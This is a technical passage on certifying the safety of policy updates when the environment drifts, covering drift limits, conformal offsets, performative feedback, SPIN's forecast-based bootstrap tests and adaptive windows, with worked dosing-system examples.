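Drift is much easier to bound when episodes are short. Suppose treatment in the dosing system consists of ten decisions, and the patients' transition probabilities change by at most 0.001 a month. At each decision, the change sends at most 0.05% of patients to a different state than before, so over ten decisions it affects at most 0.5% of them. Each affected patient's cost changes by at most 1, so any policy's mean cost changes by at most 0.005 a month, and the operator can use this as the drift limit Δ for every policy.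 This limit covers only changes in how patients respond. The theorem and this calculation both assume that the mix of arriving patients is fixed, but the clinic's new referrals changed that mix.

### Certificates that expire

With a drift limit, we can calculate how long an approval remains valid. If a test shows that a policy's cost is at most U today, and the cost can rise by at most Δ a month, the policy stays within the limit of 0.10 for at least (0.10 − U)/Δ months. For example, a certified bound of 0.08 with Δ = 0.005 lasts four months. The table gives the lifetime in months for other values.

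| Certified cost bound | Δ = 0.002 | Δ = 0.005 | Δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.08 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.095 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The waiting time uses none of the error budget, because a policy is certain to stay safe until its expiry date if the bound was correct at approval and the drift limit holds. The lifetime bound therefore covers the months of service as well as the moment of approval, a distinction that does not matter in a fixed environment. The operator has to retire or retest every policy by its expiry date, and each retest uses a share of δ like any other test.

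The baseline needs an expiry date too. If it fails its retest and no candidate passes, the operator has to stop the system or hand the decisions back to doctors.

The calculation above also treats U as a bound on today's cost, but U bounds the mean cost over the period when the test data were collected. If the data come from the latest month and the cost rose at the full rate of 0.005 a month throughout, today's cost is 0.0025 above that mean, so the certificate lasts three and a half months instead of four. Including older data requires a larger correction but narrows the statistical margin, so the best length for the test window balances the two.

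To deploy a candidate for just one month, the operator therefore adds 0.0075 to its bound, 0.0025 for the age of the data and 0.005 for the month of service. With one month's data at update 12, this lowers the highest observed average that can pass from 0.037 to 0.029. Although the drift limit is small compared with the cost limit, it reduces the highest average that the statistical margin alone would allow by about a fifth.

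These guarantees depend on Δ being a true limit on how fast the cost changes. If the cost instead rises by 0.01 a month, a policy with a true cost of 0.08 at approval crosses the limit after two months and reaches 0.12 by its expiry date. At 1,000 patients a month, it harms about 20 more patients over the last two months than a policy at the limit would. A sudden jump does more harm. The referrals raised the cost from 0.07 to 0.11 in one step, as much as eight months of drift at the assumed rate. An operator who knows which events can cause such jumps, such as a change in the clinic's admission rules, can let certificates lapse when one occurs instead of waiting for the expiry date.

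### When the new policy causes the change

A monthly drift limit is unsuitable if the update itself changes the environment. Pedestrians behave differently in front of a car that accelerates hard, so data from the old, cautious car do not describe how they will move around the new one. Importance weights corrected for the difference between two policies in the dosing system, but they require the old policy to take the new policy's actions some of the time, which a car that follows one fixed plan never does.

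In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) solve this with an offset. Their car predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps a safety radius around it, in addition to a minimum distance. They set the radius with conformal prediction, a method that derives error margins from the sizes of past errors. They run the current plan many times, record the largest gap between the predicted and actual paths in each run, and choose a radius that covers most of the gaps. To cover 90% of future runs with 95% confidence, their formula picks the 939th smallest gap from 1,000 runs.

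That radius, q, is valid for the current plan only. A new radius leads to a new plan, the new plan changes how pedestrians move, and their movements determine which radius is needed. The offset rule breaks this circle by requiring

new radius ≥ q + β × (largest change in the car's controls).

Here β is a sensitivity constant, the furthest that a pedestrian's path can move for each unit of change in the car's controls. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute it from limits on how strongly each next position depends on what came before. Let a_x and a_u be these limits for the car, with respect to its own position and its controls, and b_y, b_x and b_u the limits for the pedestrian, with respect to the pedestrian's position, the car's position and the car's controls. Over T steps,

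A = a_u (1 + a_x + … + a_x^(T−1)) and β = (b_x A + b_u)(1 + b_y + … + b_y^(T−1)).

A is the farthest the car can move from its old path, and β is the sum of the pedestrian's reactions to that movement. Both sums grow exponentially with the number of steps if the limits exceed 1. Over 50 steps, a sum with a limit of exactly 1 equals 50, while one with a limit of 1.1 is about 1,164. The proposed solution is therefore to estimate β as the steepest response in a set of trial runs. This adds another probability of error and works only under assumptions about how well the trials cover the possible plans.

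The offset depends on the new plan, and the new plan depends on the new radius, so the rule has to find both together. One version searches for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality and computes a new plan for every radius it tries. A cheaper version assumes that the plan changes by at most a fixed amount for each unit of radius. Multiplying that amount by β gives a constant κ, and the offset is at most κ times the change in radius. If κ is below 1, the smallest valid new radius has a closed form. When the measured q is below the old radius r, it is

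(q + κr) / (1 + κ),

and when q is above r, it is (q − κr) / (1 − κ). A shrinking radius therefore stops short of q, and a growing one overshoots it. In a simulation with quadcopters, the old radius was 8 m, the data called for about 1.31 m, and κ was 0.6. The rule gave (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m, and after five episodes the radius was down to about 1 m. (An episode in this paper is a whole round of runs followed by an update.) The paper proves that the radius settles down if κ is below 1/3. It did so here at 0.6, which the proof does not cover.

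A simulation with a car and one pedestrian used predictions that deliberately left out pedestrians' tendency to move away from cars. With the offset, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, the car's plan improved, and the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted zone in at least the required 90% of runs. When q was measured again each time but the offset was left out, this share fell to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the radius stopped changing. Keeping the first measured q throughout gave a smaller radius of about 0.54 and a plan that scored better on the car's objective, but the pedestrian again almost never stayed inside the zone.

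Leaving the zone does not necessarily cause a collision. In the quadcopter simulation, none of the four rules caused any collisions, with or without the offset. The paper attributes this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves and so reacted little to changes in the plan.

### Margins that make a controller worse

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) extends the offset to controllers that work with an imperfect model of a machine. Control barrier functions (CBFs) keep the machine inside a safe region, and control Lyapunov functions (CLFs) bring it to a stable state. Both can allow for a margin r of model error. If r is measured under a trusted policy, a controller built with that margin takes the machine to situations where the model's errors are different, so the margin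 may not cover them.

The paper gives an example in which a margin measured under a safe policy leads to failure. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and has to stay at or above 0. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the control u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. The trusted policy always sets u = −0.3, which in reality pushes x upwards, so it is always safe. Under this policy, the model's errors over two units of time stay below about 1.34 in 90% of runs. A controller that uses this value as its margin pushes hard in the direction that is safe according to the model, with u between 0.84 and 1.34 at the start. In reality, this drives x below 0 in every run.

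A larger margin would not help, because it would also increase the control. For any margin above 1, the control at the start is more than half the margin and the model error is at least twice the control, so the error exceeds the margin. The data already require a margin of 1.34. With a correct sensitivity constant, the offset rule would therefore yield no valid margin, and the operator would keep the trusted policy.

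In the paper's simulations the danger was smaller. A robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, with κ = 0.3 and 200 runs per episode to set the margin. The target was for the model error to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. It did so in 99.8% of runs with the offset, in 87.2% with a freshly measured margin and no offset, and in 66.8% with a margin measured once. All three methods avoided every obstacle in every run. On an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller has to keep upright, a margin measured once worked well, and only a controller without any margin failed to stabilise it. The simulations therefore show that the offset keeps the stated probability true, but not that leaving it out causes accidents in realistic systems. The 99.8% also suggests that the offset is larger than it needs to be.

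The guarantee in both papers applies to each update separately. Each measurement of q has a 5% chance of being misleading, so the union bound over the 20 episodes of the maze simulation reaches 1. To get a lifetime bound, the operator can use the shrinking level δ/(k(k+1)) for the kth update, but this requires more data. Under the papers' formula, the 20th update would need more than 450 runs instead of 200. Both papers also assume that the surroundings respond the same way over time. An operator who faces both kinds of change needs both margins, a drift limit for change over time and an offset for each update.

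### Feedback between policy and users

Some reactions go beyond a single episode. If patients learn that the dosing system gives more of the drug to people who report more pain, some will report more pain, and the mix of cases the system sees will depend on the policy it uses. Researchers call such a policy performative, because it changes what it is meant to respond to. Perdomo and colleagues set out the theory in 2020, and Sengupta builds on it. Write D(π) for the distribution of data that appears when policy π is in use. The environment has performative sensitivity ε if

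W₁(D(π), D(π′)) ≤ ε × ‖π − π′‖

for any two policies. The right-hand side measures how far apart the policies are. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points of one distribution to turn it into the other.

Suppose the operator retrains repeatedly, each time on data from the current policy. Each retraining changes the data used for the next. For losses that curve upwards in every direction, let c be the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. If εc is below 1, each change in the policy is at most εc times the one before. With εc = 0.5, a first change of size 1 is followed by changes of at most 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so the policy never moves more than 2 in total. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that this threshold is exact, so the changes need not die down when εc is above 1.

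This contraction condition guarantees stability but not safety. The policy converges to one that is the best choice for the data it generates. The condition does not keep that policy's cost below 0.10, and the policies along the way may be worse than the final one.

Sengupta's architecture, SEA, tries to build a safety test on this theory. It leaves the underlying language model frozen and allows changes only to a small adapter, which chooses among written instructions for the model, and to the harness. Because the adapter is just a short list of numbers, the distance between two versions is easy to measure, and a version of the sensitivity condition becomes usable. SEA limits each change to the adapter to the slack left in its limit on forgetting old skills, divided by ε. For changes to the harness, the gate takes the lower confidence bound on the candidate's gain over the current version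 and subtracts

ε × W₁(candidate's scores, current version's scores).

The penalty is severe because the Wasserstein distance between two sets of scores is never smaller than the difference between their averages. With ε = 0.5, the penalty removes at least half of any measured gain. With ε = 1 or more, it removes the whole gain, and an update can pass only because the gate tolerates small losses. The penalty is meant to represent how users will change the tasks they bring once the new version is in use, but it does not measure that change, because both sets of scores come from the same tasks.

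Sengupta acknowledges that the operator chooses the sensitivity ε, with no valid way to estimate it while the system runs, and that the contraction condition may fail for large language models. The lifetime bound therefore remains a conjecture for SEA.

The experiments do not settle the question either. On 52 software-repair tasks, a control run with all of SEA's algorithms switched off solved 29, and the full system, which ran without the harness gate, solved 34. A run with only the gate switched on solved 36, but the gate accepted no edits, so this run was effectively a second control. The two control runs thus differed by seven tasks, more than the full system's lead of five over the first.

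## Testing a forecast of future performance

With a drift limit, the operator must prepare for the worst change the limit allows. If costs follow a trend, the operator can instead predict future costs and test the prediction. Suppose a candidate's cost in the dosing system has risen by 0.005 a month for a year, from 0.045 to 0.10, and will be 0.105 next month. At update 12, the pooled data average about 0.0725. Adding the test's margin of 0.018 gives about 0.0905, which is under the limit, so the candidate passes. A straight line fitted to the same data predicts 0.105, which is over the limit.

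Chandak and colleagues built a safety test called SPIN (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-stationary settings) on this idea. The candidate's performance in a future episode, meaning its expected total reward, must be at least as high as the baseline's with probability at least 1 − α. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) counts SPIN among the Seldonian algorithms, which deploy a new policy only if it meets the user's constraints with high confidence.

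### From past episodes to a forecast

SPIN keeps the 2015 update loop, with separate data for the search and the test, but the test itself is new:

1. Importance weights estimate what the candidate would have earned in each past episode. Each estimate is noisy, but right on average for the environment as it was in that episode.
2. A regression fits a curve through these estimates, with the episode number as its only input.
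3. The curve, extended to a future episode, gives the forecast.
4. A bootstrap puts an interval around the forecast. The baseline gets its own forecast and interval, and the candidate passes if its lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound.

Each bound has error level α/2, so by the union bound the chance that either is wrong is at most α. The baseline needs a forecast too because its future performance is also unknown.

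The regression is ordinary least squares. Let Y be the column of estimates for episodes 1 to k, and Φ a table whose i-th row φ(i) holds the values of the chosen functions of time at episode i. The forecast for m episodes ahead is

φ(k+m) (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Y.

In an invented example, five episodes have estimates of 73, 69, 72, 77 and 79. The best straight line through them passes through 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78, so the forecast for the sixth episode is 80, compared with a plain average of 74. The forecast is a weighted sum of the five estimates, with weights −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The oldest episode has a negative weight because a low start makes the line steeper. The forecasting step comes from an earlier method, Prognosticator. In *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) observed the same effect in that method, where choosing a policy that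 would have done worse on some of the old data can help future performance.

Forecasting requires more data than averaging. If all five estimates are equally noisy, the standard error of a straight-line forecast is 2.3 times that of the average. The ratio falls towards 2 as the record grows, so a forecast of the next episode needs about four times as many episodes as an average to be equally precise. Curves with more parameters usually need even more.

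### The wild bootstrap on five data points

Computing an interval requires an estimate of how much the forecast would vary if history ran again, but there is only one history. The wild bootstrap estimates this variation by randomly flipping the signs of the errors while keeping each error in its own episode. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws episodes at random with replacement, would ignore their order. Shuffling the errors between episodes would assume that all episodes are equally noisy, which fails when different policies produced the data.

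In the example, the errors around the line are +3, −3, −2, +1 and +1. Multiplying each error by its forecast weight, squaring the products, summing them and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.61. Applying each pattern of signs to the errors produces an alternative history with its own line, forecast and standard error. The last column of the table shows the shift in the forecast divided by the new standard error.

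| Errors with flipped sign | Alternative history | Forecast | Standard error | Scaled shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73, 69, 72, 77, 79 | 80.0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Episode 1 | 67, 69, 72, 77, 79 | 82.4 | 0.60 | +3.99 |
| Episode 5 | 73, 69, 72, 77, 77 | 78.4 | 1.45 | −1.10 |
| Episodes 2 and 3 | 73, 75, 76, 77, 79 | 80.2 | 0.27 | +0.74 |

Five signs have 32 possible patterns, and each pattern gives one scaled shift. The four largest shifts are 3.99, 3.36, 2.59 and 2.42. For a lower bound at a level of 10%, at most three of the 32 shifts may exceed the cutoff, so the cutoff is the fourth largest, 2.42. The bound is then 80 − 2.42 × 1.61 = 76.1. If the baseline's upper bound is 75, the candidate passes.

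When α is 0.05, each bound has a level of 2.5%. One pattern in 32 is 3.1%, so no shift may exceed the cutoff. The cutoff is therefore the largest shift, 3.99, which lowers the bound to 73.6, and the candidate fails. The bound stays at 73.6 at any lower level because there is no larger shift to use. For this reason, *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) recommends multipliers with more than two possible values when there are fewer than about 12 independent groups of observations (here, episodes).

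The search for a candidate uses these bounds too, looking for the policy with the highest lower bound on the training data. It also rewards policies that keep some randomness in their choices, because an approved candidate produces the data for later estimates. If that candidate nearly always took the same action, the importance weights of other policies would become very large.

The supplement to *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* adds that when a policy will run for several episodes, SPIN forecasts its average performance over all of them. For the dosing system, this is a promise of safety in service, which lasts until the next test. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) applies the same regression and bootstrap to the whole distribution of returns. A hospital could use this to forecast the share of patients with very bad outcomes as well as the mean outcome.

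### The experiments

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in two simulators. In one, a recommender system chooses products for a user whose interest in each product follows a seasonal cycle. The other simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, with each episode lasting one day. The policy has two adjustable parameters and sets the insulin dose before a meal from the current blood glucose and the size of the meal. To create drift, the simulator moves the patient's body parameters, such as insulin sensitivity, back and forth between two configurations. In both simulators, the baseline was close to the best policy for the initial conditions, like a doctor's first prescription.

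The experiments ran both simulators at four speeds of change, where speed 0 is a fixed environment, with a target of at most 5% unsafe policies. The comparison method was a version of the 2015 loop that tests average past performance. The results are averaged over 1,000 parameter settings for each algorithm instead of taken from the best one. The results for the recommender with half the data reserved for testing are below, where gain is the normalised improvement over the baseline.

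| Speed | SPIN: unsafe | SPIN: gain | Ignoring drift: unsafe | Ignoring drift: gain | Forecast without a test: unsafe | Forecast without a test: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.85 | 9.4% | 0.73 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.28 | 19.8% | 0.12 | 37.6% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.21 | 15.3% | 0.07 | 40.2% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.18 | 11.9% | 0.07 | 38.6% | 0.19 |

When the environment does not change, the trend model reduces SPIN's gain by about a quarter. Under drift, SPIN gains more than the method that ignores drift and is unsafe far less often. Choosing policies by their forecast without a test led to unsafe policies in nearly 40% of cases. In the diabetes simulator, the two methods that use a test gained about the same, but only SPIN kept failures near 5%.

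SPIN's results barely depended on how it chose its candidates. When the search maximised the forecast instead of its lower bound, the unsafe share at speed 3 was 7.1%. Reserving only a quarter of the data for testing lowered that share to 5.4% but also lowered the gain from 0.18 to 0.14, because a small test set makes the test hard to pass.

### Why slow drift was more dangerous

The method that ignores drift was unsafe most often at the slowest non-zero speed. Chandak and colleagues explain that when the environment changes quickly, rewards fluctuate more, so the estimates of past performance vary more and the method's intervals widen. The test then keeps the baseline more often, which is safe.

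For example, suppose a candidate is 3 points better than the baseline in one half of the seasonal cycle and 3 points worse in the other. If each half lasts 50 episodes and testing starts with the better half, the first 50 estimates consistently show a lead of about 3 points, and the candidate passes the test just before it becomes worse than the baseline. If each half lasts five episodes, the first 50 estimates cover five good and five bad stretches. The average lead is then about zero and the spread is larger, so the candidate fails.

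Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow changes can be more deceptive than fast ones, and that assuming a fixed environment can be harmful even when change is slow. This holds for how often the test failed, but not necessarily for how much harm resulted. The failure rate counts a policy that is slightly worse than the baseline the same as one that is much worse, and the average gain was higher at speed 1 than at speed 3. The failure rate was zero at speed 0, so change must become harmless when it is slow enough. The experiments do not show at which speed between 0 and 1 the risk peaks.

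### What the 5% covers

Under the theorem behind SPIN, the probability that the interval contains the policy's true expected performance approaches 1 − α as the number of past episodes grows without limit. The theorem applies a known result about the wild bootstrap in regression, and it requires independent noise and a performance curve of the assumed type. It does not specify how many episodes are enough. One reviewer of the paper by Chandak and colleagues asked about this, and about what happens if the artificial histories do not resemble real ones.

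The failure rates of up to 6.6% may exceed the target by more than they appear to, because the pseudocode in the supplement halves the 5% error level twice. Each bound then has a level of 1.25%, so a perfectly calibrated test would fail in at most 2.5% of cases. The experiments deliberately used curves too simple to match the true trend exactly, which explains some of the excess.

The interval also covers only the expected performance in the future episode. In SPIN's model, each episode's environment varies randomly around the trend, so a candidate that meets the guarantee can still do worse than the baseline in a given episode.

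A jump in performance breaks the guarantee. If the dosing candidate's cost is 0.06 for eleven months and 0.12 in the twelfth, a straight line fitted to the monthly averages forecasts 0.080 for the thirteenth. If the cost stays at 0.12, this forecast is closer than the yearly average of 0.065 but still 0.04 too low. A further jump in the thirteenth month would not change the forecast, which uses only past months. Chandak and colleagues leave open which kinds of change in an environment produce smooth performance.

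SPIN also reuses its test data. Ideally each test would use only new episodes, but the intervals would then be much wider. Chandak and colleagues accept the error from reuse because, in their experiments, it was negligible compared with the error from ignoring drift. Tangri and Calliess restore their proof by discarding test episodes after each approval. That is harder to do here than in a fixed environment because a forecast needs a long record. Discarding last winter's data, for example, would remove the evidence of how winter affects performance.

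The 5% applies to each test separately. If 6.6% of tests fail and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 tests is about 74%.

### What a lifetime version would need

The obvious extension is to run the k-th test at level δ_k = δ/(k(k+1)). Each forecast covers a limited number of episodes, so the current policy's approval has to be renewed, and the renewal tests would count toward k too. With a test every eight episodes, the dosing system would run 125 tests a month, and the 125th would have a level of about 0.000003.

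SPIN draws 500 artificial histories per safety test. With the levels in the pseudocode, the third test would need a cutoff that only 0.1% of the histories exceed, so the cutoff would be the largest of the 500 values and could not rise any further. At the twelfth test, it would take about 12,500 draws to expect even one value beyond the correct cutoff. This obstacle is easy to remove because extra draws take little compute.

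The accuracy of the bootstrap is a bigger problem. Suppose its true error rate is always 0.002 above the stated level. This would be hard to notice in a test at 0.05. But at the twelfth test, the stated level is 0.00032 and the true rate is 0.0023, about seven times as high. Over 100 tests, the excess alone would add 0.2 to the lifetime bound. SPIN's theorem shows only that the bootstrap's error eventually vanishes. It doesn't compare that error with the stated level, which also shrinks.

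Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap …*, study this problem for genetic data, where thousands of tests share an error budget. They note that the error in approximating each test's level must be small relative to that level. For bounded data, they prove that an ordinary bootstrap achieves this if the logarithm of the number of tests grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size. The schedule δ/(k(k+1)) would easily meet a condition of this kind, because the sample grows with every update while the logarithm of 1/δ_k grows slowly.

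A lifetime version of SPIN is therefore plausible, but their result does not prove it. The result covers averages of identically distributed observations, whereas SPIN forecasts from episodes with unequal noise. It is also a large-sample result, but the first three tests, which have the least data, use three quarters of the lifetime budget.

Importance weights make small samples even less reliable. SPIN assumes that past policies gave every action at least some minimum probability, which keeps the weights bounded. But with a minimum of 0.1 and ten decisions per episode, the bound is ten billion. A sample can easily miss the rare episodes with very large weights, making both the estimate and its standard error wrong. Flipping signs cannot reveal this because it always produces a symmetric distribution, even when the real errors are lopsided. *A More Robust t-Test* (Müller, 2020) proves that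 with moderately heavy tails the bootstrap does not improve on the ordinary t-test. SPIN's estimates are bounded, but at realistic sample sizes they can behave much like heavy-tailed data.

An operator who trusts the trend model can avoid the bootstrap. The forecast is a weighted sum of independent estimates, and Hoeffding's bound extends to such sums. If the estimates lie between 0 and 1 and h_i is the weight of episode i, the margin at level α is

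√( ln(1/α) × (h_1² + … + h_n²) / 2 ).

This holds for every sample size and every level, so the shrinking schedule works as before. At update 12, a straight line fitted to the dosing system's 12,000 episodes forecasts next month's mean cost with a margin of 0.039. That is about twice the pooled margin of 0.018 but well below the 0.063 that a test on the latest month needs. The margin gives no protection if the trend is not a straight line, and the earlier caveats about reused test data and importance weights also apply.

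### Forecasts from matching periods

The curve can also fail without any jump. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) finds that Prognosticator's forecasts are sometimes far off because it extrapolates from the episode number alone. The paper's alternative, OPFV, relies on recurring regimes. To forecast a policy's value next December, it gives extra weight to past Decembers and leaves other months out of the weighted part of the estimate. A separate model, fitted to all the data, accounts for differences between one December and the next.

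Matching on the exact week rather than the half-year reduces bias but leaves less data. OPFV chooses the period by estimating both sources of error from the data. In simulations with eight seasons, its estimates from first-year data tracked the true value through the second year. When the seasons explained little of the variation, it did about as well as the other methods.

Shimizu and colleagues trained policies on one month of logs from the video app Kuaishou and evaluated them on the next month. The policy trained with OPFV had an average watch ratio (time watched divided by the video's length) of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator and 1.48 for a regression that ignores drift. The evidence for a real difference is weak because the standard deviations over ten runs were between 0.3 and 0.6. OPFV also gives a single estimate without a confidence bound, so it is not yet a safety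 test.

*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) shows that old data can still help to estimate a policy's current value if the environment changes abruptly and the dates of the changes are known. This method needs no trend model, and nor does a test that uses only a short window of recent data, but neither can forecast the next change.

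### When the policy causes the trend

SPIN assumes that the environment changes in the same way whichever policy is in use. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, give an example where this assumption fails. A robot earns 8 a day if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later earnings. A method that treats the wear as an outside trend keeps choosing to run, because running earns more on any given day. If each day of running lowers future earnings by 1%, then after 23 days the robot earns less per day than it did by walking at the start.

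Their method, OPEN, replaces the curve over time with a rule for how performance changes from one episode to the next. It assumes that a policy's performance in the next episode depends only on its performance in the current one and on which policy is in use now, and that this relationship never changes. OPEN estimates the relationship from past episodes and applies it repeatedly to forecast further ahead. Two corrections are necessary.

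The first concerns the data. If the robot mostly ran in the past, the record shows how walking performance declines when the robot runs, but the operator wants to know how it would change if the robot walked. OPEN therefore weights each pair of consecutive episodes by how likely the candidate would have been to produce both, which means multiplying their importance weights. If each episode has a weight of 1,024, as in the earlier example of ten decisions, the combined weight is about a million.

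The second correction deals with noise. The regression predicts tomorrow's performance from a noisy estimate of today's, and noise in a regression's input pulls the fitted coefficient towards zero. If the noise varies as much as the true performance does, the fitted coefficient is half the true one, however much data there is. OPEN therefore first predicts today's performance from yesterday's estimate and uses this prediction as the input. The noise in today's estimate is uncorrelated with yesterday's estimate, so the bias disappears as data accumulate, provided both relationships are linear.

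The experiments covered the robot, a car whose engine weakens with hard driving, the dispatch of air ambulances that wear out with use, and the diabetes simulator. OPEN usually predicted future performance with less error than Prognosticator and than methods that used a sliding window or ignored change. This was true even for diabetes, where the policy does not affect the drift. Chandak and colleagues attribute the diabetes result to Prognosticator's sensitivity to the choice of curve. When change was fast, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied widely.

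OPEN provides no intervals, and the OPEN paper says that using it as it stands in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible". According to the paper, practitioners have to choose between intervals that assume a fixed environment and a forecast that allows for change but has no intervals.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li et al., 2025) proves a central limit theorem for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict, and derives confidence intervals from it. These intervals are also large-sample approximations, so they do not solve the problem of very small error levels. They apply to the parameters of the prediction model and do not test whether a new policy will be safe.

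## Windowed and discounted tests

An operator who trusts a drift limit Δ but not any particular trend can test each candidate on recent data and widen the margin by the drift that Δ allows. The main choice is how far back to look.

### The margin of a window

Suppose the operator of the dosing system tests a candidate on the last w months, with n episodes in each, and wants to bound its mean cost over the coming month. By Hoeffding's bound, the sampling error exceeds √(ln(1/α)/(2nw)) with probability at most α. Drift adds a second error. The mean cost in the latest month differs from next month's by at most Δ, the cost in the month before by at most 2Δ, and so on up to wΔ. The average of these differences is Δ(w+1)/2, so the whole margin is

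√( ln(1/α) / (2nw) ) + Δ(w+1)/2.

This covers the mean over the coming month. Covering every moment of that month adds another Δ/2, which gives the 0.0075 that an operator with one month's data had to add earlier. For n = 1,000, α = 0.01 and Δ = 0.005, the margins are:

| Window (months) | Sampling error | Drift penalty | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0480 | 0.0050 | 0.0530 |
| 4 | 0.0240 | 0.0125 | 0.0365 |
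| 5 | 0.0215 | 0.0150 | 0.0365 |
| 12 | 0.0139 | 0.0325 | 0.0464 |
| 24 | 0.0098 | 0.0625 | 0.0723 |

With two years of data, the margin is wider than with one month. The best length follows from setting the derivative of the margin with respect to w to zero. Writing A = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) for the sampling error of a single month, the best window is

w* = (A/Δ)^(2/3),

and the margin that remains is 1.5 × A^(2/3) × Δ^(1/3) + Δ/2. In the example, w* is 4.5 months and the margin is 0.036. If the environment changed eight times more slowly, the best window would be four times as long, but the main part of the margin would only halve.

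Extra data also help less than they would in a fixed environment. Ten times as many episodes a month would divide a pure sampling error by 3.2, but here they only halve the margin, from 0.036 to 0.018. A stricter level lengthens the best window slightly. At the level used for update 12, the best window is about five and a half months and gives a margin of 0.043, compared with 0.063 for a test on one month's data and 0.018 for a test that pools the whole year and ignores drift.

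Short windows are also less sensitive to a wrong drift limit. Suppose the cost rises by 0.01 a month, twice the assumed limit. The five-month bound then falls below next month's cost about 5% of the time instead of the guaranteed 1%. It would do so more often if Hoeffding's margin did not have some slack when costs are rare. The twelve-month bound falls below next month's cost almost every time.

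### Letting the data choose the window

If the operator does not know Δ, the data can suggest a window. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, estimate the bias of a long window by comparing it with every shorter one. If the one-year average and the three-month average differ by more than their sampling errors can explain, the older data probably come from different conditions. For a window of k periods, the estimated bias is the largest value, over all shorter windows i, of

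|average over k − average over i| − (sampling margin of k + sampling margin of i),

or zero if all these values are negative. The method picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and sampling margin.

The true bias of a window is the largest gap between the current mean and the mean of any period in the window. If all the sampling margins hold at once, the estimated bias is at most twice the true bias, because each of the two averages it compares differs from the current mean by at most the true bias of the longer window. Han and colleagues deduce that the error of the final estimate is at most three times the smallest sum of true bias and sampling margin over all windows. With drift of at most Δ per period, the method reaches the optimal rate, an error proportional to Δ^(1/3), without knowing Δ. If the environment was constant for the last K periods and very different before,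 the method does about as well as one that knows K.

The method was tested on choosing among prediction models for two real problems. In the first, the models estimated the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, which drifts slowly. In the second, they predicted apartment prices in Dubai, using 211,432 sales over 16 years with more abrupt changes. The table compares the adaptive window with fixed windows, measured in weeks for the preprints and months for the apartments.

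| Window | Preprints: excess error (thousandths) | Apartments: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 1.9 | 0.095 |

A fixed window does well on both problems only by luck. The 16-period window matched the adaptive one here, but an operator could not have known that in advance. The adaptive window was close to the best on the apartments and about 40% worse than the best on the preprints.

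Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, extend the idea by choosing a window for estimating a quantile, such as the cost that 95% of patients stay below. Their method needs no upper limit on costs. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, do without an explicit window. They write the record as an overall average plus differences between neighbouring stretches of time, set a difference to zero if it is small relative to the noise, shrink the others, and rebuild the latest value. For example, monthly averages of 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.12 have an overall average of 0.075. Adding half the difference between the two halves of the record gives 0.09, and then adding half the difference between the last two months gives 0.12, if neither difference is shrunk. If the noise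 is large enough to remove both differences, the estimate stays at 0.075.

### Why an accurate estimate is not a certified bound

All these methods ignore changes that are smaller than the noise. For example, if the observed averages equal the true costs, the candidate whose cost was 0.06 for eleven months and 0.12 in the twelfth has a one-year average of 0.065, which is 0.055 below the latest month. With an overall error level of 0.01, the method of Han and colleagues allows a sampling margin of about 0.067 for one month and 0.011 for the year. The sum of these margins is larger than 0.055, so the method estimates zero bias, uses the whole year, and estimates a cost of 0.065 when the true cost is 0.12.

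The guarantee still holds, because it allows an error of up to three times 0.067, or 0.20. Han and colleagues used much smaller margins in their experiments than the theory requires. With those margins, the method would pick three months and estimate 0.08, also under the limit of 0.10.

The operator cannot fix this by adding the guaranteed error to the estimate, because the guarantee depends on the true bias, which the operator cannot determine from the data. The error bound of Baby and colleagues also depends on unknown quantities, the true differences between stretches of time. These results establish that the estimate is nearly as good as possible, but they don't give a number that the operator can compute and compare with 0.10.

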